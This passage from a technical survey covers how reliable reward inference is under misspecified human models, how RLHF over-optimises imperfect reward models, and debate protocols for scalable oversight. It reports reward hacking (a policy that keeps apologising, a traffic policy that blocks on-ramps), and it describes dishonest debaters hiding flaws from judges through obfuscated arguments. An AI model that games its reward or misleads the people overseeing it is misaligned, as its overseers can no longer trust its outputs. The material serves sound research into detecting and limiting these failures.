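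d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

The STARC distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that gives all policies the same value is at distance 0.5 from every reward function that does not. An error of 0.5 can also mean swapping someone's first and second choices. For a single choice between three options, suppose the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the inferred ones are 1, 2 and 0. Subtracting the averages leaves (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which are 60° apart, so the STARC distance is 0.5.

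A small STARC distance also limits the harm from using the wrong reward function. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for the worst case, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. An earlier measure, EPIC, lacks this property because it ignores redistribution, and it can assign a distance close to 1 to reward functions that rank policies identically. EPIC's advantage is that, unlike STARC, it does not depend on the environment's dynamics.

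### Robustness as a condition on the inverse

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat a behavioural model as a function f that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person really behaves according to another function, g. Given the true reward R*, the algorithm observes g(R*) and returns some R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

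1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition is the guarantee itself. The second rules out cases in which g happens to avoid the model's blind spots, and the third ensures that the algorithm is never given behaviour that is impossible under its model.

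An engineer would want a guarantee for every g close to f. A model g is a δ-perturbation of f if the two produce policies within δ of each other for every reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that, subject to the third condition, f is ε-robust to all such perturbations if and only if reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart under f.

The proof uses the fact that the inferred reward satisfies f(R̂) = g(R*), which is within δ of f(R*). If f always gives reward functions more than ε apart policies more than δ apart, R̂ must be within ε of R*. Conversely, suppose R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart but f gives them policies within δ. Then a person with reward R₁ can behave as f predicts for R₂ while departing from the model by at most δ, and the algorithm can infer R₂ instead of R₁.

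Skalse and Abate describe this as a continuity condition on the inverse of f. A numerical analyst would call it a statement about conditioning, although Skalse and Abate do not use that word. The change in behaviour, δ, corresponds to an error in the data, and ε is the resulting forward error.

If the algorithm must consider all reward functions, no continuous behavioural model meets the condition for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. This includes the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models. The condition fails because ηR and −ηR are opposites for every positive η, but both lead to nearly the same random behaviour as η shrinks. Excluding short reward functions does not help, because a reward function can be long and still represent almost no preference. For example, if two options have rewards of 100.01 and 99.99, most of the length comes from the part the two rewards share.

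Except in trivial cases, the optimal model violates the second condition for small ε even when it is exactly right, because the best policy doesn't determine how the person ranks the others.

### Two options

The simplest case is a single choice between options A and B. Let D be the reward of A minus the reward of B. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses A with probability

σ(βD) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD)).

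The algorithm observes how often the person chooses A and solves this equation for D. It infers the wrong preference if an error moves the observed probability across one half, so the tolerance for error in that probability is |σ(βD) − ½|.

| D, with β = 1 | Predicted choice of A | Error that reverses the inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | more than 0.25 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | more than 2.5 points |
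| 1 | 73.1% | more than 23.1 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | more than 45.3 points |

Suppose the person slightly prefers A, with D = 0.1, but B comes first on the menu, and habit moves 4 per cent of their choices from A to B. The person then chooses A 48.5 per cent of the time, and the algorithm infers that they prefer B.

Skalse and Abate do not compare their theorem with the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem, but in this example the tolerance for error equals that distance. The question "which option does this person prefer?" is ill-posed at D = 0, where an arbitrarily small change in behaviour reverses the answer. The distance from the predicted behaviour to that point is |σ(βD) − ½|. The theorem allows D to be arbitrarily close to zero, so its worst-case tolerance is zero, just as no single positive tolerance covers every matrix when some are arbitrarily close to singular.

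This suggests recovering a positive tolerance by considering only reward functions whose shortest version, before it is divided by its length, has a length between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. For the Boltzmann-rational model with finitely many states and actions, there is then a positive δ for every ε. This is because the shortest versions form a closed and bounded set, different ones produce different policies, and a continuous one-to-one map on such a set has a continuous inverse. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not apply because it requires a set that includes every reward function of some length, including those that express almost no preference. In the two-option example, ignoring values of D below 0.1 leaves a tolerance of at least 2.5 percentage points.

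The example also shows that the verdict depends on the measure. STARC distance jumps from 0 to 1 when the sign of D is wrong, however small D is, but choosing the wrong option leaves the person worse off by only |D|. An error of e in the choice probability can reverse only preferences smaller than about 4e/β, so the possible loss is roughly proportional to the error. With an error of 2.5 percentage points, the possible loss is about 0.1 if β = 1, but about 10 if the person chooses very erratically, with β = 0.01. Small tolerances are therefore most worrying where people choose almost at random despite high stakes.

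A wrong value of β, by contrast, cannot reverse the inferred preference. If the algorithm uses 2β instead of β, it infers D/2, which has the same sign. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that, in every environment, any error in β under the Boltzmann-rational model, or in α under the maximum-causal-entropy model, only rescales the reward and so leaves the inferred preferences unchanged. The scale would matter if we wanted to add up several people's preferences.

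### A slightly wrong discount rate

Skalse and Abate prove that if the algorithm assumes a discount rate even slightly different from the person's, it cannot achieve any ε below 0.5. This holds for all three standard models in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Any error in the assumed transition probabilities has the same effect.

The explanation uses an environment with three states. From s₀ an agent can go directly to s₂ or take a detour through s₁. Suppose the direct step gives a reward of 1, both steps of the detour give 0, and the episode ends at s₂. The direct route is then better by 1 under any discount rate.

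Now add γ₁x to the reward for moving from s₀ to s₁, and subtract x from the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂. This is potential shaping with Φ(s₁) = x. An agent that discounts at γ₁ sees no change in the value of the detour, because γ₁x − γ₁x = 0. For an agent that discounts at γ₂, the value of the detour changes by

γ₁x − γ₂x = (γ₁ − γ₂)x.

Suppose the algorithm assumes a discount rate of 0.99 when the person's is 0.98, and let x = 200. The two steps of the detour then have rewards of 198 and −200. Both reward functions fit the person's behaviour perfectly under the assumed rate, so the algorithm may return either. If an AI system plans with the second one and the correct rate of 0.98, it values the detour at 2 and the direct route at 1, so it takes the detour that the person avoids. Any x above 100 has this effect. Halving the error in the discount rate only doubles the x required, so the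 tolerance for error is zero if x can be any number.

The figure of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. With a large enough x of either sign, the reward functions that fit the behaviour include pairs that are almost opposite under the true rate, so the distance between them is close to 1. No true reward function can be much closer than 0.5 to both. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal reward functions, but their formula gives 0.71 for orthogonal ones.

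Errors in the dynamics work the same way. Suppose an action leads to one outcome with probability p and otherwise to another. Adding (1 − p)y to the first outcome's reward and subtracting py from the second's leaves the average reward unchanged. If the real probability is q, the same change shifts the average by (q − p)y. Skalse and Abate also describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right may slide diagonally up or down instead. One reward function could give 1 for any move to the right, and another −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If the three moves are equally likely, both average 1, so an observer cannot tell them apart from behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent doesn't slide, going right still earns 1 under the first function but −1 under the second.

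In each case a small error multiplies a quantity, x or y, that the observed behaviour does not limit. Choosing the smallest-norm reward function that fits the behaviour, a form of regularisation, would limit it. In the three-state example with β known, this function assigns about 0.34 to the direct step and −0.34 and −0.33 to the two steps of the detour. With the correct discount rate, it gives the direct route an advantage of 0.997, compared with a true value of 1, so an error of 0.01 in the rate has almost no effect here. But the method assumes that people's rewards are no larger than their choices require, whereas someone who takes out a loan does receive a large benefit followed by a large cost.

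### How much the worst case settles

Skalse and Abate note as a limitation of their framing that a single pair of reward functions is enough to show that a model is not robust, even if the inference would be accurate for most reward functions. They suggest considering only a set of likely reward functions, such as simple ones. If the true reward is in this set with probability 95 per cent, the algorithm also chooses from the set, and the model is ε-robust on it, then the inferred reward is within ε of the true one with probability at least 95 per cent. They warn that choosing the set is not straightforward, because it has to contain the true reward.

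Worst-case reasoning cannot guide decisions without some restriction on the possibilities it considers. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all reward functions that fit the demonstrations. If the rewards are unbounded, every policy has infinite worst-case regret in some problems, so the criterion rates them all equally.

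The full characterisation of the misspecification a model tolerates is more permissive than the theorems about single parameters suggest. For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models, f is ε-robust to misspecification with g exactly when, for every true reward function, a person who behaves according to g acts as f predicts for some reward function within ε of the true one. A person may therefore misjudge their own interests slightly, provided they pursue the mistaken version in the way the model describes. Skalse and Abate nevertheless conclude that guaranteeing accurate inference in real situations may be prohibitively difficult, and they recommend combining IRL with other data sources and examining the learned rewards carefully.

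### A linear bound and the assumption behind it

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. Their reward function has parameters θ, and the algorithm picks the value θ̂ under which its model of the person gives the observed actions the highest probability. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence, the average of log(true probability / predicted probability) over the person's own actions.

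Hong and colleagues first show that, with continuous actions and a finite set of demonstrations, a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model can lead the algorithm to a θ̂ with a large error. In their example, the person's reward favours actions near 0, but the person also greatly overvalues a range of actions around 1 that is so narrow it hardly affects the KL divergence. If the only recorded action happens to be 1, the algorithm infers the opposite preference. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur at exactly the recorded actions.

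Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards in θ at a rate of at least c everywhere. Then the average squared error satisfies

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound. Let L(θ) be the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the person's actions. Since θ̂ minimises L and L has curvature of at least c, L(θ*) − L(θ̂) is at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖². It is also at most the KL divergence, because that is exactly how far L(θ*) lies above the lowest value any model could achieve. This argument needs log-concavity only for the algorithm's model, which an analyst can check, whereas Hong and colleagues also assume it for the person's behaviour.

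For two options, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of choosing A. With β = 1 and D between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045. Suppose D = 1. The model then predicts that the person chooses A 73.1 per cent of the time, but the person does so 70 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is 0.0024, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.33 in D. The algorithm infers a D of 0.85, an error of 0.15.

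The two groups' theorems are compatible. In the three-state example, changing x does not affect the predicted behaviour, so the curvature in that direction is zero and no positive c exists. Strong log-concavity therefore excludes the reward functions that Skalse and Abate use as counterexamples. Hong and colleagues also explicitly assume that the demonstrations identify a unique reward, and they measure error by Euclidean distance in θ. In the two-option example, their bound guarantees the right preference only if D is larger than the error it allows.

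Log-concavity can fail even with a single parameter. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. As θ increases, the probability of going up falls and then rises again, so similar behaviour can come from very different rewards. They warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could unknowingly make a catastrophically bad inference.

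They also bound the KL divergence for particular biases. If the person discounts at γ* and the algorithm assumes γ̃, it is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. This is proportional to the error in the discount rate, but the constant can be enormous. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. A divergence that large would mean that the model typically underestimated the probability of the person's action by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰, so the limit is useless in this case.

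They found much lower sensitivity in their experiments. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted future rewards too heavily, and the algorithm had to infer the reward for reaching a goal. In the game Lunar Lander, it had to infer the player's intended landing site. In both settings, the reward error rose gradually with the KL divergence. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the algorithm's model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred landing site fell steadily.

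These experiments support the claim that ordinary biases need not have drastic effects. But each experiment had only one unknown number, so there was no unlimited x to multiply a small modelling error. Human values have many more dimensions, and it is much harder to ensure that behaviour reveals all of them.

### Watching the same person in different environments

One can collect demonstrations that identify the reward instead of assuming that behaviour already does. Earlier work had shown that observing an expert under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough. In the three-state example, suppose a second environment sends the agent straight to s₂ after the first step of the detour. The person's choice there depends only on the rewards for the direct step and the first detour step. With the original reward function the direct step is better by 1, but with x = 200 it is worse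 by 197, so the two reward functions are easy to tell apart. If the algorithm still assumes a discount rate of 0.99 instead of 0.98, it gets the reward for the second detour step wrong by about 1 per cent. That error can still matter when large rewards nearly cancel, but it is no longer unlimited.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. For each environment, they calculate how strongly the expert's best policy would respond to a change in each direction of the reward parameters. If the policy would not respond to a change in some direction, demonstrations in that environment can never reveal that direction. Their algorithm first cycles through all the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add the most information.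 They prove that the worst-case loss across these environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. A new environment may bring an additional loss from directions that none of the training environments revealed, and more demonstrations cannot reduce this loss.

Most of the benefit in one test came from using varied environments. After 100 demonstrations across ten substantially different environments, the worst-case loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.029 with active selection and 0.032 with simple rotation. With all the demonstrations in one environment, it was 0.18. In a maze task, active selection often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. The expert wandered at random there, which revealed that all the other squares were worth the same.

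The simulated experts in these tests fitted the behavioural model exactly. In an appendix, Villin and colleagues extend the theory to an expert who behaves as if they had a slightly different reward function. The guarantee then gains one term, proportional to the true reward the expert loses by behaving this way. More demonstrations do not remove this term, but it stays bounded. A wrong temperature counts as an error of this kind because their measure of value includes the bonus for randomness. The resulting loss grows with the square of the relative mismatch in temperature.

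However, this guarantee covers only a very small perturbation set. The proof requires the expert's apparent reward parameters to lie within 1/(ηB H(H + 1)) of the true ones, ignoring differences in directions that no available environment reveals. η plays the role of β, B bounds the size of the features that describe each action, and H is the number of steps. With the values from the paper's experiments (η = 20, B = 1 and H = 100), this distance is 1/202,000, while the whole parameter vector may have a length of up to 1. The true tolerance may be far larger, because the constants in such proofs tend to be conservative, but nobody could rely on a larger tolerance without a better proof or a test.

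The assumption also requires one nearby reward function to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. Skalse and Abate's characterisation allows the same kind of misspecification. But someone with false beliefs about the dynamics, or with hyperbolic discounting, may seem to have a different reward function in each environment.

Varied environments can at least help expose such a person. In a single environment, the maximum-causal-entropy model can fit any behaviour that gives every action a nonzero probability, by setting each action's reward to α times the logarithm of its observed probability, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. When one reward function has to explain behaviour in several environments, a wrong model will often fit badly, and the user can take the misfit as a warning, as with a large residual in linear algebra.

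## Optimising a reward model that contains errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models to give answers that people like. Developers sample pairs of responses to many prompts and ask people which response in each pair is better. They train a reward model, usually another language model, to give every response a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the original language model so that its responses score highly. This step generates far more responses than people could judge, so the reward model scores them instead.

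The reward model may be wrong because it misinterprets people's choices, as in the previous section, or because it was trained on too little data. People mostly compare responses from the reference policy, the language model before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then makes other responses common, including some that were previously so rare that nobody checked their scores. Adaptive controllers had a similar problem when they changed their gains.

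*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy kept apologising because apologies scored highly, and training collapsed. This is an example of reward over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses stalls or falls. The usual precaution is to subtract from the score a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence of the new policy π from the reference policy π₀. This divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's responses.

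### An amplification factor for reward errors

Fix a prompt, and let e(y) be the reward model's score for response y minus its true reward. Under the reference policy, this error has a mean ē and a standard deviation σ, which developers can estimate by checking a sample of responses. Optimisation shifts the mean error by

E_π[e] − E_π₀[e] = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1) · (e(y) − ē).

The right side is an average, under the reference policy, of a product of two quantities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the product of their root-mean-square sizes. Therefore

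shift in mean error ≤ √χ² · σ, where χ² = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)².

The sum χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. The bound holds only if the reference policy can produce every response that the new policy can. With a smaller factor, the bound would not hold for every error with standard deviation σ, because an error proportional to π/π₀ − 1 reaches it.

The factor √χ² works like a condition number. Multiplying the error measured where the reward model was checked by this factor gives a limit on the error on the optimised policy's outputs. Developers set this amplification by choosing how far to optimise, whereas a condition number is a property of the problem.

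Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. A response that outscores a fraction u of all responses becomes nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The average of the square of this ratio is n²/(2n − 1), and subtracting 1 gives

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that this is an upper bound even when some scores are tied, under a mild assumption about how scores relate to responses. The corresponding upper bound on the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The amplification factor is about 2.7 at n = 16 and 11.3 at n = 256, and it grows like √(n/2) for large n.

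### A rare flaw that selection finds

Suppose the true quality of the reference policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores 255 of every 256 responses exactly right. The remaining one contains an effusive apology, is of average quality and receives 8 points too many. The standard deviation of the error is only 0.5. In a test on random pairs, more than 99 per cent contain no such response, and someone who checks 100 responses has a 68 per cent chance of seeing none.

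| n | KL divergence, at most | Rise in mean error, at most | Actual rise in mean error | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.66 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.82 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 1.04 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 7.8 | 0.06 |

The mean score rises with each row of the table, from 2.1 to 7.9, while true quality peaks and then falls almost to its starting value. At n = 256 the error is close to its limit, because the overrated responses are almost exactly the ones that best-of-256 selects.

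Fluri and colleagues argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low training error does not ensure low regret. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result for every method of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy, and let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of some better policy from the reference. For any method, there are cases in which it falls short of the better policy by at least a quarter of √C · ε. A better algorithm therefore cannot remove this amplification of the error when the goal is to match a policy far from the reference.

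Huang and colleagues show that the regret of best-of-n can grow like √n · ε, and they propose an alternative that penalises the chi-squared divergence. With the penalty fixed, drawing more candidates never pushes its performance below the guaranteed level. They tested both methods on school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the language model and up to 8,192 candidate answers. With a weak reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6 per cent, while the penalised method barely changed it. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the penalised method by 12.4 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The best size for the penalty depends on ε and C, which the user may not know.

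Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring a reward model by its squared error, which depends on the scale of the scores, as does the Euclidean distance between reward functions. They instead count how often the reward model misjudges which of two typical responses is better, and measure success by how often the chosen response beats one from the reference policy. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen. It still over-optimises when n is large, and the example above has a pairwise error below 1 per cent, so a user cannot tell from a low pairwise error how large n should be.

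### Chi-squared and KL penalties

The amplification bound can also give a lower bound on the gain in true reward, which is what a developer cares about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward function whose correlation r with the true reward is positive under the reference policy. By the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

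Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). Optimisation can raise the mean of the remainder by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², which gives their theorem:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

The correlation in the example with the apologies is 0.89. Suppose a second reward model has the same correlation, but its errors are normally distributed and independent of true quality. Best-of-1,024 with this model raises true quality by 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 with the first. For the second model, the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.63 at n = 16, where the actual gain is 1.58, and guarantees nothing beyond about n = 50. The guarantee is this weak because it relies only on the correlation,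 so it must also hold for the first model.

The theorem suggests penalising √χ² instead of the KL divergence. If the new policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely, that response contributes 6.9 to the average that defines the KL divergence, but about 1,000 to the one that defines χ². Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, instead of comparing only their choices of action in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the choice of actions, but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

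They trained policies in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. Without a penalty, the policy learned to block the on-ramps, which let the motorway flow freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs in four of the environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

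| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic control | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.73 | same as actions only |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | same as actions only |

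Any penalty was far better than none. In the glucose simulation, including the states in the penalty made much more difference than replacing KL with chi-squared. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same, and the advantage of chi-squared in RLHF (0.13) was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty (0.27). The figures use the best penalty size for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true reward. Their formula for the size requires the correlation r, which a developer would have to estimate from human judgements.

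### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and true quality is light-tailed, such policies are no better than the reference policy in the limit as the divergence goes to zero.

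Suppose a reference policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. A new policy copies it, except that one response in 100,000 scores above a million, compared with one in 10¹⁸ under the reference policy. The new policy's mean score is about 15 higher, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.0003, because the logarithm of the increase in likelihood is about 30 and applies to so few responses.

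The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would rule it out. But this works only if the error has a finite standard deviation. If scores exceed t with probability 1/t^1.5, the standard deviation is infinite and the same construction also defeats the chi-squared penalty.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the units of text that language models process) and, with the larger reward model, 16,000 sequences generated by a language model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one for 1 per cent of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain only about 0.02 in mean score, which is too little to justify the divergence. However, the search covered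 a tiny part of the possible sequences, and typical behaviour is weak evidence about an extreme tail, as it is for the growth factor in Gaussian elimination.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. The independence condition seems to fail in practice. The apologies in the example show why independence matters. No error exceeds 8 points, but every response with that error is mediocre, so selecting for high scores eventually selects for mediocrity. They think a dependence of this general kind explains why over-optimisation occurs with reward models whose scores look light-tailed.

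### Measuring over-optimisation

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation with a method that most later studies have copied. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges and labels the data used to train a smaller proxy, so the researchers can measure the true reward throughout. They found that the gold reward at first rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then peaks and falls. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

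Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a model with normally distributed rewards, that M comparisons and a KL divergence of K can raise the true reward by at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the proportion of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise this limit. With p = 1 and no limit on K, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37 per cent.

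Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training for future work.

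Accuracy on fixed test questions cannot reliably replace these measurements. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason in text before giving a verdict. On validation tests, they consistently beat models that answer directly, but the advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when developers optimise a policy against them. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends judging the final system with new human comparisons and adversarial prompts, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

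### Optimising against the worst reward in a set

The counterpart of robust control in RLHF is to choose the policy that does best under the worst reward function in a set around the learned one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a simple rule for one such set. If the uncertainty about a response's reward is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation v, the policy should be trained on the adjusted reward

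μ − v²/(2β),

where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. With β = 0.5, a response with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 is worth 2, while a safer one with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.2 is worth 2.46. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference but also deducts more for uncertainty.

Other methods treat the data distribution as uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains the reward model to do well on every distribution within a distance ρ of the training distribution, then makes the policy optimisation step robust too. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. These sets of distributions can cover a change in the mix of users or prompts. But if all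 the annotators overvalue apologies, reweighting their comparisons does not reveal the error.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow the scores of all the responses to a prompt to be wrong by a total of δ. They compare maximising the worst-case reward with minimising the worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the same reward function. Suppose there are two responses with scores of 1 and 0, and δ = 2. Maximising the worst-case reward means choosing each response half the time, which ignores the scores. Minimising the worst-case regret means choosing the higher-scoring response 75 per cent of the time. The second policy is better if the reward model has ranked the responses correctly and worse if it has not.

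To choose δ, Wang and colleagues compare the proxy with a stronger reward model on a small set of prompts. They then let δ grow in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the reference. Their justification is the inequality

mean error under π ≤ (KL + log E_π₀[e^(λ|e|)]) / λ,

where the mean is of the absolute error and λ is any positive number. They treat the second term as a constant, but it is infinite for every λ if the errors are heavy-tailed. So this way of sizing the set relies on the same assumption about tails as the KL penalty. It also needs a better judge than the proxy, both for the initial comparison and for tuning how fast δ grows.

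In the experiments, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7 per cent of pairs. None of the runs used an explicit KL penalty.

| Training method | Highest gold reward reached |
|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 1.20 |
| GRPO, another standard method | 1.27 |
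| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Worst-case regret, with δ growing | 1.43 |

Maximising the worst-case reward produced a third less improvement than PPO, so it was conservative in the way that H-infinity designs can be. The regret objective avoided that loss, although its simpler version still did slightly worse than PPO. These figures measure each method at its peak, which the researchers found using the gold model. A developer without a gold model would not know when to stop training, and the peaks do not show how much protection either robust method gives if training continues too long.

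## Debate protocols that require stable arguments

Training on human feedback works only where people can tell a better answer from a worse one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed extending human judgement to harder tasks by training two AI systems to argue about an answer while a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who wins. The judge need not examine the whole case. If one debater presents a calculation of 10,000 lines, the other can name the line that is wrong, and the judge checks only that line.

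In theory, debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems with no known polynomial-time solution. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges, many on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

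Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is a large number that a quick test shows to be composite. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but identifying which one would require factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is harder than testing, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

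The honest opponent can reply only that each step has some small chance of being wrong. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and someone misjudges the probability of each by 0.001. The error in the conclusion's probability can reach 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, or about 0.095 if the steps fail independently. With an error of 0.01 per step and independent failures, the argument would fail 63 per cent of the time. A judge who cannot tell 0.999 from 0.99 at each step therefore cannot tell whether to trust the argument.

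### Theorems with an error-free judge

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by having one debater write out the entire argument in steps a person could check. The opponent names a faulty step and the judge examines it. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, and the honest debater needs little more computation than the argument takes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can still be too much computation, because the version people can check may be infeasibly long even when the AI can reach the answer in a few steps.

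The simplest of these theorems treat human judgement as an oracle that is always right. One wrong answer at the disputed step decides the debate wrongly, so the proof gives no tolerance for the judge's errors. A further theorem allows a judge who answers "yes" to each question with some probability. It requires the argument to be K-Lipschitz, which means that

change in the probability of the conclusion < K × largest change in the probability of any judgement.

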